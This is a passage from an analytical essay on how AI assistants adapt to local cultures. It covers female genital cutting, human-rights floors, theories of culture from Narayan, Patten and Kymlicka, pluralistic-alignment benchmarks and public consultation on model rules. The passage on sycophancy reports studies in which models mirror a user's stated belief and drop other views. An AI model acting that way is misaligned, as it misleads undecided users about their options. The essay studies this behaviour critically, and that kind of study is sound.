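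Most women who undergo cutting are not in Ahmadu's position. In the 2019–20 survey, 65 percent of Gambian women who had been cut were cut before they turned five. The person who bargains with patriarchy is usually a mother, who may agree to the cutting because she expects her daughter to be shunned otherwise. Her reasons deserve the same serious attention as those of the Pirzada women, but her daughter bears the harm. Narayan's defence of choice therefore covers Ahmadu's decision about herself but not a parent's decision about a baby.

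Her two figures are still useful for judging how an assistant talks to that mother. An assistant that assumes she is a dupe will lecture her, and one that assumes she is a prisoner may offer only a hotline number. The assistant would do better to ask what she expects to happen if she refuses, and who in the family decides. The founder of the Gambian fathers' clubs says he started them after women told him they wanted to abandon cutting but felt they could not make the decision. Sometimes a woman simply lacks information. Baldeh's wife, who had also undergone cutting, had the same pain as her daughter and had thought it was normal.

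### Do cultural prompts change a model's judgement?

None of the audits described so far tested whether naming a country or telling a model to respect its values makes the model more willing to approve of cutting or a similar injury. Jeripity Venkata varied the country, but only in ordinary family and personal dilemmas. Samway and colleagues used scenarios about governments, and Chang and colleagues varied only the language.

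The way developers measure cultural alignment may lead models to approve of harmful practices. The World Values Survey asks how far a man can be justified in beating his wife. If researchers score a model by how closely its answers match a country's, the model scores higher by being more tolerant of wife-beating in countries where respondents were more tolerant of it. This is harmless if the model is describing those respondents, but it becomes a problem if a developer trains an assistant on the same score and the assistant then gives the answers as its own judgement.

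Researchers could easily test this directly by having an assistant answer the same mother with no country named, with "I am from The Gambia" added, and with a hidden instruction to honour Gambian traditions. They could then record whether each reply described, explained, advised, endorsed or helped. An overall score for cultural fit would not separate a reply that only became more tactful from one that told her to go ahead, and that difference matters most.

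### Is a human-rights floor parochial?

A human-rights floor is a set of protections that no localization may remove. OpenAI's red lines are a partial example. For female genital cutting, a floor would mean that no government, developer or system prompt could make an assistant recommend cutting a child, help arrange it, or withhold the health risks from someone who asked. The assistant would not have to condemn the practice in every reply. A woman with severe period pain needs to know that cutting may be the cause and that a doctor can help, but the assistant can let her form her own opinion of her mother's role.

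Critics have called such standards parochial since before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights existed. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how the planned declaration could be more than a statement of Western European and American values. The question was fair, because when the UN adopted the declaration in 1948, colonial powers still ruled most of Africa, including The Gambia, and the people they ruled had no vote on it.

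People outside the West have shaped human rights standards. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2003 the African Union adopted the Maputo Protocol, a treaty on women's rights that requires states to prohibit female genital cutting, and The Gambia ratified it two years later. In June 2026 Colombia became the first Latin American country to ban cutting, after Emberá Indigenous women campaigned against the practice in their own community.

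This history shows that the prohibition on cutting is not foreign to Africa or to Indigenous Colombians, but not everyone it binds agrees with it. In 2020, most Gambian women who had undergone cutting did not. Anyone defending the prohibition as a minimum standard has to accept this, because a protection that lapsed whenever a majority disliked it would not protect girls. The case for it is that cutting injures girls who have no say in the matter.

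The plaintiffs in The Gambia also appeal to rights. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that taking part in cultural life is a human right under the Universal Declaration, and that it belongs to individuals as well as communities. They add that cultural freedom must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and respect for human dignity. So a floor has to rank one right above another rather than simply set human rights against culture. Here a child's right not to suffer permanent injury has the stronger claim, since she can still join in her community's life without being injured.

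The charge of parochialism is most damaging when it concerns the practices a floor leaves out. Many countries that forbid every form of female cutting, including a ritual prick that removes no tissue, let parents have a healthy boy circumcised. Surgeons in some of them also operate on intersex infants, whose sex characteristics do not fit the usual definitions of male or female, to make them look more typical. Ahmadu and other defenders of cutting have pointed to the contrast with boys. The usual answer is that female cutting generally does much more damage and has no medical benefit, whereas circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV from women. This answer is good for the severe forms of cutting but weak for the prick.

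If developers set a minimum standard for all cultures by naming forbidden practices, they will probably name practices from cultures other than their own. It would be fairer to state the reason for forbidding them, which is that nobody should permanently injure a child without medical need. American developers who adopted that rule would also have to decide what their assistant tells parents in Ohio who ask about circumcising their son.

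## If cultures are not fixed wholes, is there anything left to respect?

A rule against injuring children does little to answer the ordinary questions people ask an assistant, such as whether to lend a brother money or how to say no to a boss. Developers who adapt these answers usually say they are respecting a culture. Narayan's argument makes that justification harder to defend, since members of a culture disagree about its values and powerful members often decide which version counts. Several philosophers think critics like her reject too much of the idea of a culture.

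### Whose values fill the gap?

Suppose OpenAI accepts Narayan's critique and stops relying on the Indonesian government, religious advisers and survey averages, because none of them represents all Indonesians. ChatGPT still has to answer users, so it keeps giving the advice it learned from mostly English text. A defender of localization can object that the critics have only removed the sources that could have challenged the makers' own values.

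The sociologist Tariq Modood (1998), in *Anti‐Essentialism, Multiculturalism and the 'Recognition' of Religious Groups*, noticed a similar turn in British politics. Multiculturalists had argued against nationalists that there was no single way of being British. Once their view became respectable, academics used much the same argument against the multiculturalists, accusing them of treating minority cultures as frozen and uniform. The argument is harder on minorities because a majority already has schools and courts that work in its language, while a minority has to describe itself to ask for the same thing.

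Doing nothing does favour the makers. But Narayan criticises the packaged idea of Western culture as well as the Indian one, so her argument doesn't favour an American default over an Indonesian one. Developers have to compare the two on the evidence. She also rejects the final authority of insiders but not their testimony. An Indonesian family counsellor cannot say what all Indonesians value, but she probably knows much better than an engineer in San Francisco what tends to happen after a woman stops speaking to her brother.

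### Culture as a shared upbringing

A more basic objection is that cultures are real and people can lose them. The political philosopher Alan Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, describes a dilemma of essentialism facing defenders of minority cultures. If they treat each culture as uniform, they get the facts wrong and may help to oppress members who disagree. If they treat cultures as fluid and contested, they seem unable to say which cultures exist or whether one is dying.

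Patten accepts that cultures are fluid and contested but still tries to define them. On his account, people share a culture to the extent that the same formative conditions shaped them and those conditions differ from the ones that shaped other people. The conditions include families, schools, workplaces, the media and language. They need not produce the same beliefs, since some people embrace what they grew up with and others rebel against it, just as siblings react differently to the same parents.

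Patten compares his "social lineage account" of culture with the way many biologists define a species. Members of a species vary too much, and share too many traits with other species, for a list of traits to define the species. Biologists therefore often define it as a population with its own line of descent, which breeds largely in isolation from others. Patten likewise defines a culture as a group with its own line of descent, which brings up its new members largely in isolation from other groups.

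Patten's account also distinguishes a culture that changes from one that disappears. Patten takes an example from John Terborgh, who wrote about Misael, a Machiguenga man in the Peruvian Amazon whose skill with the bow was legendary. Misael moved his family to a river town with a better school, where he had to take menial work. Terborgh thought the culture was being lost because the children would not hunt, speak or think like their father. Patten agrees that it was being lost, but because Machiguenga people no longer control most of the influences on the children. In Quebec in the 1960s, values changed dramatically as the hold of traditional Catholic life collapsed. But French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that made the changes, and went on to bring up the next, so their culture continued.

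This definition avoids most of Narayan's critique because it requires no core values. When Narayan asks what she shares with every other Indian woman, Patten could answer that the same state and laws have shaped them all to some degree, though different languages and religions have also shaped them differently. Someone can belong to several cultures at once, and Patten concedes that which groups count as cultures depends partly on what the inquirer wants to know. This is close to Narayan's claim that the facts don't fully determine the boundaries between cultures. He also accepts that cousins on opposite sides of a border can belong to different cultures, since different states have helped to form them. The Ewe fit this account reasonably well in Ghana and less well in Togo.

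In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013), Patten answers the political theorist William James Booth, who had objected, among other things, that Patten's account of cultural continuity begs the question. The account says that a culture continues when its members control the upbringing of new members. This seems circular, because one has to know who the members are before applying the test. Patten can trace them back a generation at a time to people who once lived under the same institutions. The starting point is then historical and somewhat vague, but it need not be a set of values.

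A developer can infer little from this definition about what any member believes, but can infer something about what members are likely to understand. An Indonesian woman who grew up in Indonesia will probably know what *malu* implies, which arguments her relatives will use and what she may lose by refusing them, even if she rejects the whole arrangement. An assistant can use this knowledge without assuming that she agrees with her relatives.

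Patten's account also gives a reason for localization other than matching people's values. He counts schools, media and forms of discourse among the influences that pass on a culture. If most Indonesian children did their homework with ChatGPT, it would plausibly be one of these influences, and Americans would control it. Indonesians could then reasonably want a say in it, even if its answers matched their average survey responses.

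Patten's test for control is whether members of the culture hold most of the important positions or make up most of the participants. A chatbot run by Abu Dhabi's ruling family could pass. The test shows that a culture is continuing, but not that those in charge treat other members fairly. Patten acknowledges that some cultures may be too oppressive to have any value.

### Do multicultural policies cause essentialism?

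Kymlicka thinks critics of multiculturalism have blamed the wrong people. *The essentialist critique of multiculturalism* (Kymlicka, 2014) responds to the political theorist Anne Phillips, who wrote in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) that multiculturalism had become a "cultural straitjacket". Kymlicka complains that critics jump between academic theories, government policies and everyday talk without saying which of them confines people.

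Kymlicka considers these targets separately. The philosophers Kwame Anthony Appiah and Seyla Benhabib criticise his theory for treating cultures as units to preserve, but neither wants to abolish Quebec's language and self-government rights. Appiah says he objects to the rationale for the language policy, not its particulars. Phillips examined how British officials handled cases such as forced marriage and dress codes, and found that they often understood the issues well. She still worries about a public mood in which people assume that minorities act from culture and white people from reason. Kymlicka shares that worry but thinks more multicultural policies would help, citing research that found less ethnic stereotyping in countries that have them.

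That evidence is thin, as he partly concedes, because tolerant countries may be more likely to adopt the policies. *Beyond liberal multicultural toleration* (2013) argues that his idea of toleration still depends on an essentialist view of groups. His challenge to the critics is harder to dismiss. He asks them to name one right supported by multiculturalists that they, the critics, would take away, and says that none of them does.

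Modood (2013) adds in *The strange non-death of multiculturalism* that people who describe multiculturalism as separatist or relativist never cite the texts, speeches or policies that promoted separatism or relativism. In an earlier book, *Multiculturalism* (2007), he wrote that "the charge of essentialism is itself essentialist". He meant that ordinary people hold some crude beliefs about their culture and some that are not crude, and that the critics single out the crude ones as what multiculturalism really is.

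Both men also object to a double standard. Nobody tells Danes to merge with a larger German-speaking country on the ground that their wish for a state of their own is merely cultural, so it is unfair to demand that Catalans be indifferent to having one.

Narayan can accept nearly all of this. She objected to particular people who presented some members' values as everyone's, and a right to schooling in French attributes no values to anybody. The same distinction applies to AI. A model that works well in Kannada, or handles Indonesian inheritance law correctly, serves people with different values, but instructing it that Indonesians put family harmony first attributes that value to its users. Kymlicka wants critics to identify who is essentializing, and here it is whoever wrote the instruction.

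### When a minority needs one voice

Indigenous peoples often have to show that they are one people before a court or government will listen to them. James Clifford's *The Predicament of Culture* (1988) describes the case of the Mashpee Wampanoag of Massachusetts, who sued in the 1970s to recover land and first had to prove that they were a tribe. Over the centuries they had become Christians, married outsiders and stopped speaking their language in daily life. The jury decided that they had been a tribe in 1834 and 1842, but not in 1790 or 1976, and they lost. The federal government recognised them as a tribe in 2007. People with this kind of experience may hear the claim that cultures are fluid as one more argument for taking their land.

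The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak gave the best-known answer. In a 1985 essay, she discussed a group of historians trying to recover the consciousness of Indian peasants. She doubted that peasants had a single consciousness to recover, but defended the attempt as "a strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest". Strategic essentialism, as people came to call it, means a group presents itself as united for a particular political purpose while knowing that it is more varied.

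Members of a group that adopts essentialism for political ends may forget that it was a strategy. Indian nationalists used the idea of a spiritual India against the British, and Indian women still had to contend with that idea long after the British had left. Spivak later complained that people had used her phrase "strategic essentialism" to justify essentialism and had ignored the word "strategic".

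Another question is who presents a culture. The anthropologist Jane Cowan studied activists in Greece who campaigned for recognition of the Macedonian minority and urged people of Macedonian origin not to call themselves Greek. Many felt they were both and resented having to choose. Kymlicka replies that the activists had no power to force anyone. He says they were one voice in a debate, most of their audience rejected their appeal, and a democracy cannot forbid people to say what a good Macedonian should do.

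That reply would not cover an assistant that the activists had been allowed to instruct. The assistant would give every Macedonian who asked the same account of Macedonian identity, and most would not know where it came from. Spivak required the political interest to be "scrupulously visible", and a hidden system prompt would conceal it. Also, a group that speaks with one voice to a land court is addressing outsiders. When a company turns the same statement into advice for the group's own daughters, a claim against the majority becomes what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction.

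### "It is only a statistical guess"

A developer may say that none of this applies to a local default, which is a guess about what the next user is likely to want, not a claim about the essence of Indonesians. The developer may add that the unadapted assistant also relies on a guess, made with worse information. Patten's account gives this defence some support, since he holds that a shared upbringing makes some preferences and options more common without defining the culture by them. Surveys support it too, as a respondent's country predicts their answers slightly overall and more strongly on some subjects.

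Whether the defence works depends on how much harm each mistake does, as well as how many people each default suits. Suppose 1,000 Indonesian women ask about a difficult brother, and advice to be patient would suit 700 of them while advice to set limits would suit the other 300. If both mistakes do equal harm, patience is the better default. But if telling a woman to be patient when she needs to set limits does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the patient default does 900 units of harm (300 × 3) and the other does 700. Setting limits becomes the better default once wrongly advising patience is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as wrongly advising limits.

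Suppose some of the women add that they have tried patience for ten years. Perhaps 70 of the 700 would write this, and 180 of the 300. Of these 250 women, 180, or 72 percent, need advice about setting limits, so that advice is now the better guess. An assistant that was guessing would change its advice. If it keeps recommending patience, its developer can no longer call the default a guess.

The defence also depends on measured frequencies. Someone who writes "Indonesians value harmony" into a prompt without checking is relying on a stereotype, and surveys taken where people are afraid to answer may be little better. A frequency can support only a prediction about what people want or believe, not a judgement about what they should do.

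A default may also change the people it describes. If more daughters defer to their parents because an assistant tells families that daughters here do so, the next survey will seem to confirm the guess.

### Respect without a package

Phillips proposes keeping multiculturalism but giving up the view of culture that often goes with it. She accepts that people are cultural beings, but she wants policy to start from individuals who make choices, often under pressure.

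Patten objects that Phillips still says majority and minority cultural groups deserve equal treatment, but does not explain what makes them cultural groups. His distinction between culture and identity may help fill this gap. People can treat someone as a member of a group, and discriminate against that person for it, whether or not he or she had the same upbringing as its other members. If a company's assistant serves Norwegians well and Somalis in Norway badly, the company is treating people unequally, and one can say so without a theory of Somali culture.

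In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), the philosopher Serene Khader addresses the suspicion that whatever replaces local values must be Western. She defends a universal feminism defined as opposition to sexist oppression. She argues that Western feminists have often confused such opposition with features of their own societies, above all a woman's economic independence from her relatives. Where women rely on kin for land, childcare or protection, pushing them towards independence can take away that support and add paid work to the housework they already do. She rejects the assumption that women can be treated justly in only one form of society.

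On this view, an assistant could hold that nobody may force a woman to marry without adding that she should move out and put herself first, which is the advice Barkin's friend received. Under Khader's position, people can still disagree about which arrangements are oppressive, and a powerful outsider may still judge badly. But the disagreement is about what an arrangement does to women, and people in Jakarta can take part in it on the same terms as people in California.

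### The same dispute in AI ethics

Philosophers of technology have a similar disagreement about the rules for AI, which Coeckelbergh (2025) describes in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*. Universalists want a minimum set of principles that everyone accepts, like the one the theologian Hans Küng based on human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Pluralists such as Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro expect common ground to emerge from dialogue between cultures, and fear that a list drawn up beforehand will be Western. Coeckelbergh leans towards the pluralists, though he warns against using cultural difference as an excuse.

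As an example of a difference that global rules should take seriously, he contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia. This relies on the package picture, even though the article was written to avoid Western arrogance. South Korea has a strict data-protection law, and many East Asians object to surveillance. If this contrast decided who took part in the dialogue, someone who spoke for harmony would represent East Asia, and a Korean privacy campaigner would look Westernized.

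In *Multicultural conversations* (Modood, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who defends multiculturalism, said that the "multi" in the word makes him uncomfortable because it implies that cultures can be counted. He also admitted that he had once said too little about the conditions dialogue needs.

Coeckelbergh sees nationalism as a related obstacle because it makes governments unwilling to listen to one another. As a fallback, he suggests that states could agree on minimal rules out of self-interest, since all of them would be worse off without any. That might work for weapons or surveillance, but it would do little for dissenters, who are not represented when governments negotiate. His more practical proposal, to involve people from many backgrounds before setting the standards, works better without the contrast between Europe and East Asia.

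### What survives of Narayan's critique

The surveys were already evidence against her remark that cultural labels are arbitrary, and the remark fails because Patten can explain what makes a culture distinct. People who use her critique against minority languages, land claims or self-government are misapplying it.

Her denial that cultures have given core values still stands, since Patten bases his definition of culture on it and Kymlicka insists that members must be free to reject what they inherited. These objections do not undermine her account of selective labelling either. Strategic essentialism makes that account more important, because somebody has to decide when to end the strategy.

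There is still plenty to respect. Misael valued his skill with the bow but moved to town for his children's schooling. Respect for Machiguenga culture could mean a good school in his village with Machiguenga teachers, so that the next father does not face the same choice, but it could not mean advising Misael to stay because Machiguenga men are hunters.

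## How could an assistant adapt to a place without essentialism?

Suppose Misael had asked an assistant whether to move his family to the river town. It could have told him what the school offered, what work he was likely to find, and what other Machiguenga families had gained and lost by moving, without taking a view on what a Machiguenga man should want. To build an assistant that adapts in this way, developers need a way to find out when local people disagree, and they have to decide what the assistant does in those cases.

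### Showing, adopting and matching views

Researchers who want models to reflect human disagreement call their aim pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three kinds, which would treat a daughter who wants to refuse an arranged marriage quite differently:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What the daughter gets |
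|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Her own view among the others, even if she never states it |
| Steerable | Adopts a particular view when someone tells it to | Help with refusing, if she knows to ask for it |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Support only as often as local people would give it |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". This definition could leave out the people who most need to be included. If 3 percent of a district think a daughter may refuse her parents' choice, they are hardly a significant swath, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for a moral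 view. A developer can avoid part of the problem by counting opinion across the whole country and by treating any choice the law protects as reasonable, however few people make it.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of views on a question models' replies represent. They had 1,208 Americans each write their views on three questions from a set of 60 and rate how well the replies of eight models represented those views. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

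For example, participants held six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that covered only two of them, the most common, held by about 61 percent of participants, and another held by about 5 percent, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its share of supporters, the same reply would score about 0.66. A developer who reported only the second figure would hide the fact that the reply left out four viewpoints.

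The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the measure that counts every viewpoint equally. They sometimes missed even the largest viewpoint, since they averaged 0.48 on the proportional measure and a model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.52. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and all the participants lived in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria and tested the range of views separately for a country or a group within one. So there is little evidence on whether an assistant can show an Indonesian daughter the range of Indonesian opinion, which is the kind of pluralism that would help her most.

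Steerable pluralism covers two very different instructions. A user can ask the assistant to argue from her own view, or a developer can tell it to answer as a typical member of her group. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines both in one task, in which the model adopts either a specific perspective or the majority perspective of a demographic group. The first kind of steering helps the daughter, while the second instructs the assistant to answer with her parents' view.

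In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested the second kind. They adapted four small models to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, and counted an answer as right if it was the group's most common one. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unadapted models chose the target group's answer 29 percent of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this only to 30 percent, and the best training method raised it to 41 percent.

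The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. Democrats started with a better match than Republicans and also gained more, so the gap roughly doubled. Training also changed how readily the models gave in to users on unrelated questions, and the effect varied by group. The researchers measured only the top answer and make no claim about the spread of opinion within a group. A Republican who disagrees with most Republicans could therefore be worse off with a model that scores well on this test.

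Distributional pluralism has the clearest target, because surveys measure how a population's answers are distributed. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,763 pairs of a survey question and a country. In 56.8 percent of them, no single answer had more than 60 percent support, yet models given only the country's name tended to concentrate their predictions on one answer. The researchers instead had a model invent several perspectives for each combination of traits such as age, gender and religion, then averaged the answers. This cut the distance between the predicted and real distributions by about a third for three of the four models tested, and by 11 percent for the fourth.

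One result suggests that the simulated groups do not closely resemble real ones. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting the groups by their estimated size, although weighting should have worked better if the model had predicted each group's opinions accurately.

An accurate national figure can also hide errors about every group it covers. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, which could be parents and daughters. Suppose 80 percent of parents and 20 percent of daughters think a daughter should accept the match. A model that reversed these percentages would still predict the national figure of 50 percent exactly.

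An assistant that picked its advice at random, in proportion to local opinion, would still give bad advice. Including those proportions in the answer is more useful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest presenting each view with its level of support, though they warn that models were poor at this. A daughter who learned that three in ten people around her would support her could decide for herself what to do with that information.

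### Three replies to one question

Suppose the woman with the arranged match lives in Bandung and asks in Indonesian whether she has to marry the man. She mentions that she feels nothing for him and that her parents say love comes after the wedding. A parochial assistant might answer:

> No. You are an adult, and this decision is yours alone. Tell your parents directly that you won't marry someone you don't love, and set a boundary if they push back. If they can't respect it, you may need some distance from them.

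An assistant with instructions about Indonesian values might answer:

> In Indonesian culture, marriage joins two families, and parents choose with their children's future in mind. Love often grows after the wedding. Take time to get to know him. If you still have worries, ask an aunt to raise them gently, so that nobody loses face.

An assistant that adapts to Indonesia without essentialism could write:

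> You don't have to marry a man you feel nothing for. Indonesian law requires both people to agree to a marriage, and forcing someone to marry is a crime. Indonesians disagree about what a daughter should do in your position. Some daughters accept their parents' choice and are glad of it. Others ask for more time, set conditions or refuse, and some Muslim scholars in Indonesia teach that parents may not force a daughter. Do you want to refuse him, or are you still unsure? What do you think would happen at home if you said no?

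The last reply states the law because the woman asked whether she has to, and the law answers part of that question regardless of anyone's values. Indonesia's 1974 marriage law requires the agreement of both spouses. A 2022 law on sexual violence made it a crime to force someone to marry, expressly including in the name of cultural practice. The reply that defers to Indonesian culture mentions neither law, though Indonesia's own parliament passed both.

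Knowing local law would also improve the parochial reply. "This decision belongs to you alone" is true if a woman is refusing a marriage, but misleading if she wants to marry someone else. In a Muslim marriage in Indonesia, a male guardian, usually the father, has to give the bride in marriage. If he withholds his agreement without good reason, she can ask a religious court to let another guardian act. A woman who cut off her father on the assistant's advice might learn this only when she tried to marry. Where the law is worse for women, the assistant should say so just as plainly, so that she knows what obstacles she faces.

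The reply then describes a disagreement among Indonesians, so that refusing a match does not look like something only foreigners do. It can cite Marah Rusli's 1922 novel *Sitti Nurbaya*, about a young woman who marries a rich man she does not love to save her father from debt. Indonesians still say "this is not the age of Siti Nurbaya" when parents press a match. A traditionalist could object that the Dutch colonial government's publishing house issued the novel, but that objection does not apply to the Indonesian Women Ulema Congress, a movement of Muslim scholars that declared against forced marriage in 2022 and argued from Islamic sources.

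The woman has not said that she is Muslim, so the reply reports the scholars' view as part of the local dispute without treating them as her authority. It gives no percentages, because an assistant without a reliable survey on the question should not make up a figure.

The reply starts from what she said she feels and what she asked, and uses her location in Indonesia only to work out which laws and arguments she is likely to meet. This follows Tronto's account of care in *Moral Boundaries*, which has four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and finding out how the person receiving care responds. Each phase calls for its own virtue, and the virtue of the last is responsiveness. A responsive carer considers the other person's position as that person expresses it, which Tronto distinguished from putting oneself in their place.

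The first two replies are written for an imagined person, an American in one and a typical Indonesian in the other, and both give complete advice without finding out whether it meets the woman's need. The third reply ends with questions to find that out. Many users will not answer them, so the law and the options have to come first, where they are useful even to a woman who reads the reply once and closes the app.

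An assistant can consider someone's position as she expresses it without agreeing with it, but models often do agree, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split real people's answers to open questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's reply covered. Replies covered fewer claims once the user revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes pluralism that "does not survive contact with the user". A model may show a wide range of views across all its users while mirroring each of them, so the mirroring can escape notice.

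This matters most to a woman who is undecided. If she writes that a good daughter probably ought to obey, a sycophantic assistant will help her obey without telling her that she may refuse. Zhong and colleagues found that conversation moved models' answers away from the group's typical ones, but a model can also use a conversation to infer what the user wants to hear. A responsive assistant would accept that she is inclined to obey, tell her about the law anyway, and help her with whichever choice she makes.

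### Benhabib's conditions as tests

Developers set most defaults before any user has typed a word, so they also need a way to check them in advance. Benhabib, one of Kymlicka's critics, offers one in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), where she sets three conditions for a democracy to let cultural and religious groups run some of their own affairs. Nobody may have lesser rights because of the group they belong to. People must choose their own membership rather than be assigned to a group merely because of their birth. Members must also be free to leave, although Benhabib accepts that they may lose some of the group's privileges if they do.

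A developer can check whether a local default treats users as equals by sending the system the same question from a daughter and from a son, or in Indonesian and in English. The replies may suggest different helplines or address the user differently, but if one mentions the right to refuse, the other should too. Five of the seven systems that Chang and colleagues tested would fail, since their replies to a woman with a controlling boyfriend varied by language.

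Taken strictly, the condition of self-chosen membership is too demanding for an assistant, because it would forbid any guess about a user's culture and an assistant has to start somewhere. A chatbot's guess also doesn't bind a woman the way a state does when it registers her as a Muslim. A weaker version of the condition is workable. The assistant can use a woman's location to settle which law applies to her, but not her religion or how far she defers to her father. It can guess about those, but it has to drop a guess when she contradicts it. If she mentions that she has left Islam and the assistant suggests three messages later that she talk to her imam, it is treating her as a member of a group she left.

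Freedom to leave means that a user can switch off the local values without giving a reason and still keep the local language and law. The easiest way for Indonesian speakers to avoid the default values may be to write in English, which works for a graduate in Jakarta who knows English but not for her cousin in a village who doesn't.

A religious leader might object that these conditions are liberal, and that his community does not think of membership as something people choose. This objection has some force against Benhabib's proposal for states, because a state that adopted it would limit the community's authority over marriage and divorce. He would have to accept much less with a setting in an assistant. Members who are content with the default never have to change it, and he would have to explain why other members should not be able to.

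The tests have a more serious gap. The daughter who is merely unsure will not look for a switch, so a default could pass every test without her learning that anyone disagrees. The default itself has to show the disagreement, which is possible only if someone has recorded it.

### Recording disagreement

Benchmark makers usually keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. AlKhamissi and colleagues want them to map the controversies instead and accept several conflicting answers as valid. Annotators would record their reasons, and researchers would check later whether views had changed. The published data would describe the positions and institutions of the people involved, and community members would help decide which disagreements matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues also suggest comparing how lawyers, religious authorities, activists and ordinary speakers use an idea such as kinship or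 authority.

On arranged matches in Indonesia, a benchmark built this way would record what the statute requires, what different parents and daughters expect, what the women scholars argue, and perhaps that most of the annotators were graduates in Jakarta. It would not label "parents choose the husband" acceptable or unacceptable, and a model would do well by describing the dispute correctly. Such a record takes much longer to make than a list of majority answers, and it gives no simple score for ranking models, which AlKhamissi and colleagues recognise as the reason developers prefer the simpler kind. In a small village, noting an annotator's age, sex and position could also reveal which woman had dissented.

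An assistant still cannot tell from a record of opinions what a particular remark means. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) applies the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description to this problem. Geertz's example was the difference between a twitch and a wink. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but only the wink is a message, and an observer needs to know the situation to tell them apart. Similarly, a mother who says "Love comes after the wedding" may be passing on what happened to her, repeating what people say on such occasions, or warning her daughter that the discussion is over. An assistant that has learned only that Indonesian parents say this cannot tell which she means.

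Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model needs a representation of a limited cultural setting, it must be able to produce answers that reflect that setting in depth, and the answers must connect to the context and intention in the user's message. They conclude that alignment exists only in particular interactions, so no general score can show that a model is "aligned with Singapore". The third condition protects a dissenter because the model must interpret her message. The first could still harm her if developers treated a nation as a setting with a single outlook, so it matters that they define the setting narrowly, for instance as the negotiations before a wedding in one city. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it.

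Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, come closest to giving instructions a developer could follow. They think developers, by concentrating on suppressing biased output, have taught models to avoid identity altogether. Avoiding it also does harm. Clinicians have long missed autism and attention disorders in girls, partly because they expected girls to show the same signs as boys, and an assistant that ignored a child's sex could repeat the mistake. Reading Narayan as advice to ignore culture carries a similar risk, because an assistant that does not know what a guardian is would serve the daughter in Bandung poorly.

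Instead of avoidance, they propose that a model work out which identities might matter, state which ones it is relying on and why, ask for the context it lacks, and express its uncertainty, including any conflict between the values of the people affected. It should also invite correction, for example by saying "if this doesn't fit your situation, tell me". In the daughter's case, the assistant might add that it has assumed she lives in Indonesia and that its answer changes if she does not.

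To see whether chatbots can already do this, Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several of them and sorted their answers by theme. The chatbots often described group tendencies as probabilities and invited correction, but they applied their principles inconsistently and sometimes fell back on what the researchers call generic "fairness talk". This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a model that explains well in an interview how it would treat a user's identity may act differently when a frightened user asks for help.

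### Who gets asked

Some AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to draft a constitution, or set of principles, for a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's. The two organizations turned the statements with wide support into the constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with the principles that Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic reported that the model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles and otherwise performed about as well.

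The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

Such an exercise is also limited in what it can do for dissenters, because the organizers kept only statements that had support across the groups of participants. They rejected a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. These are close to the two sides of the dispute between the daughter and her parents, and the method removed both. That is a sensible way to write a short list of rules for everyone, but a record of local values needs to keep the views that the list leaves out. In a random sample of 1,000 Indonesians, a view held by 4 percent would have about 40 supporters, which is enough to show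 that the view exists but far too few to win a vote.

OpenAI says public feedback led to many of the changes to its Model Spec since 2024, and that this feedback came through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs." In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from the United States and other countries to rank possible replies to sensitive requests, and compared their rankings with the Spec. OpenAI reported that the rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, it revised some passages and declined to make other changes. This is more consultation than most companies have done. But 1,000 people spread over many countries include too few from any one country to show where people there disagree with each other, and OpenAI alone decided which objections to accept.

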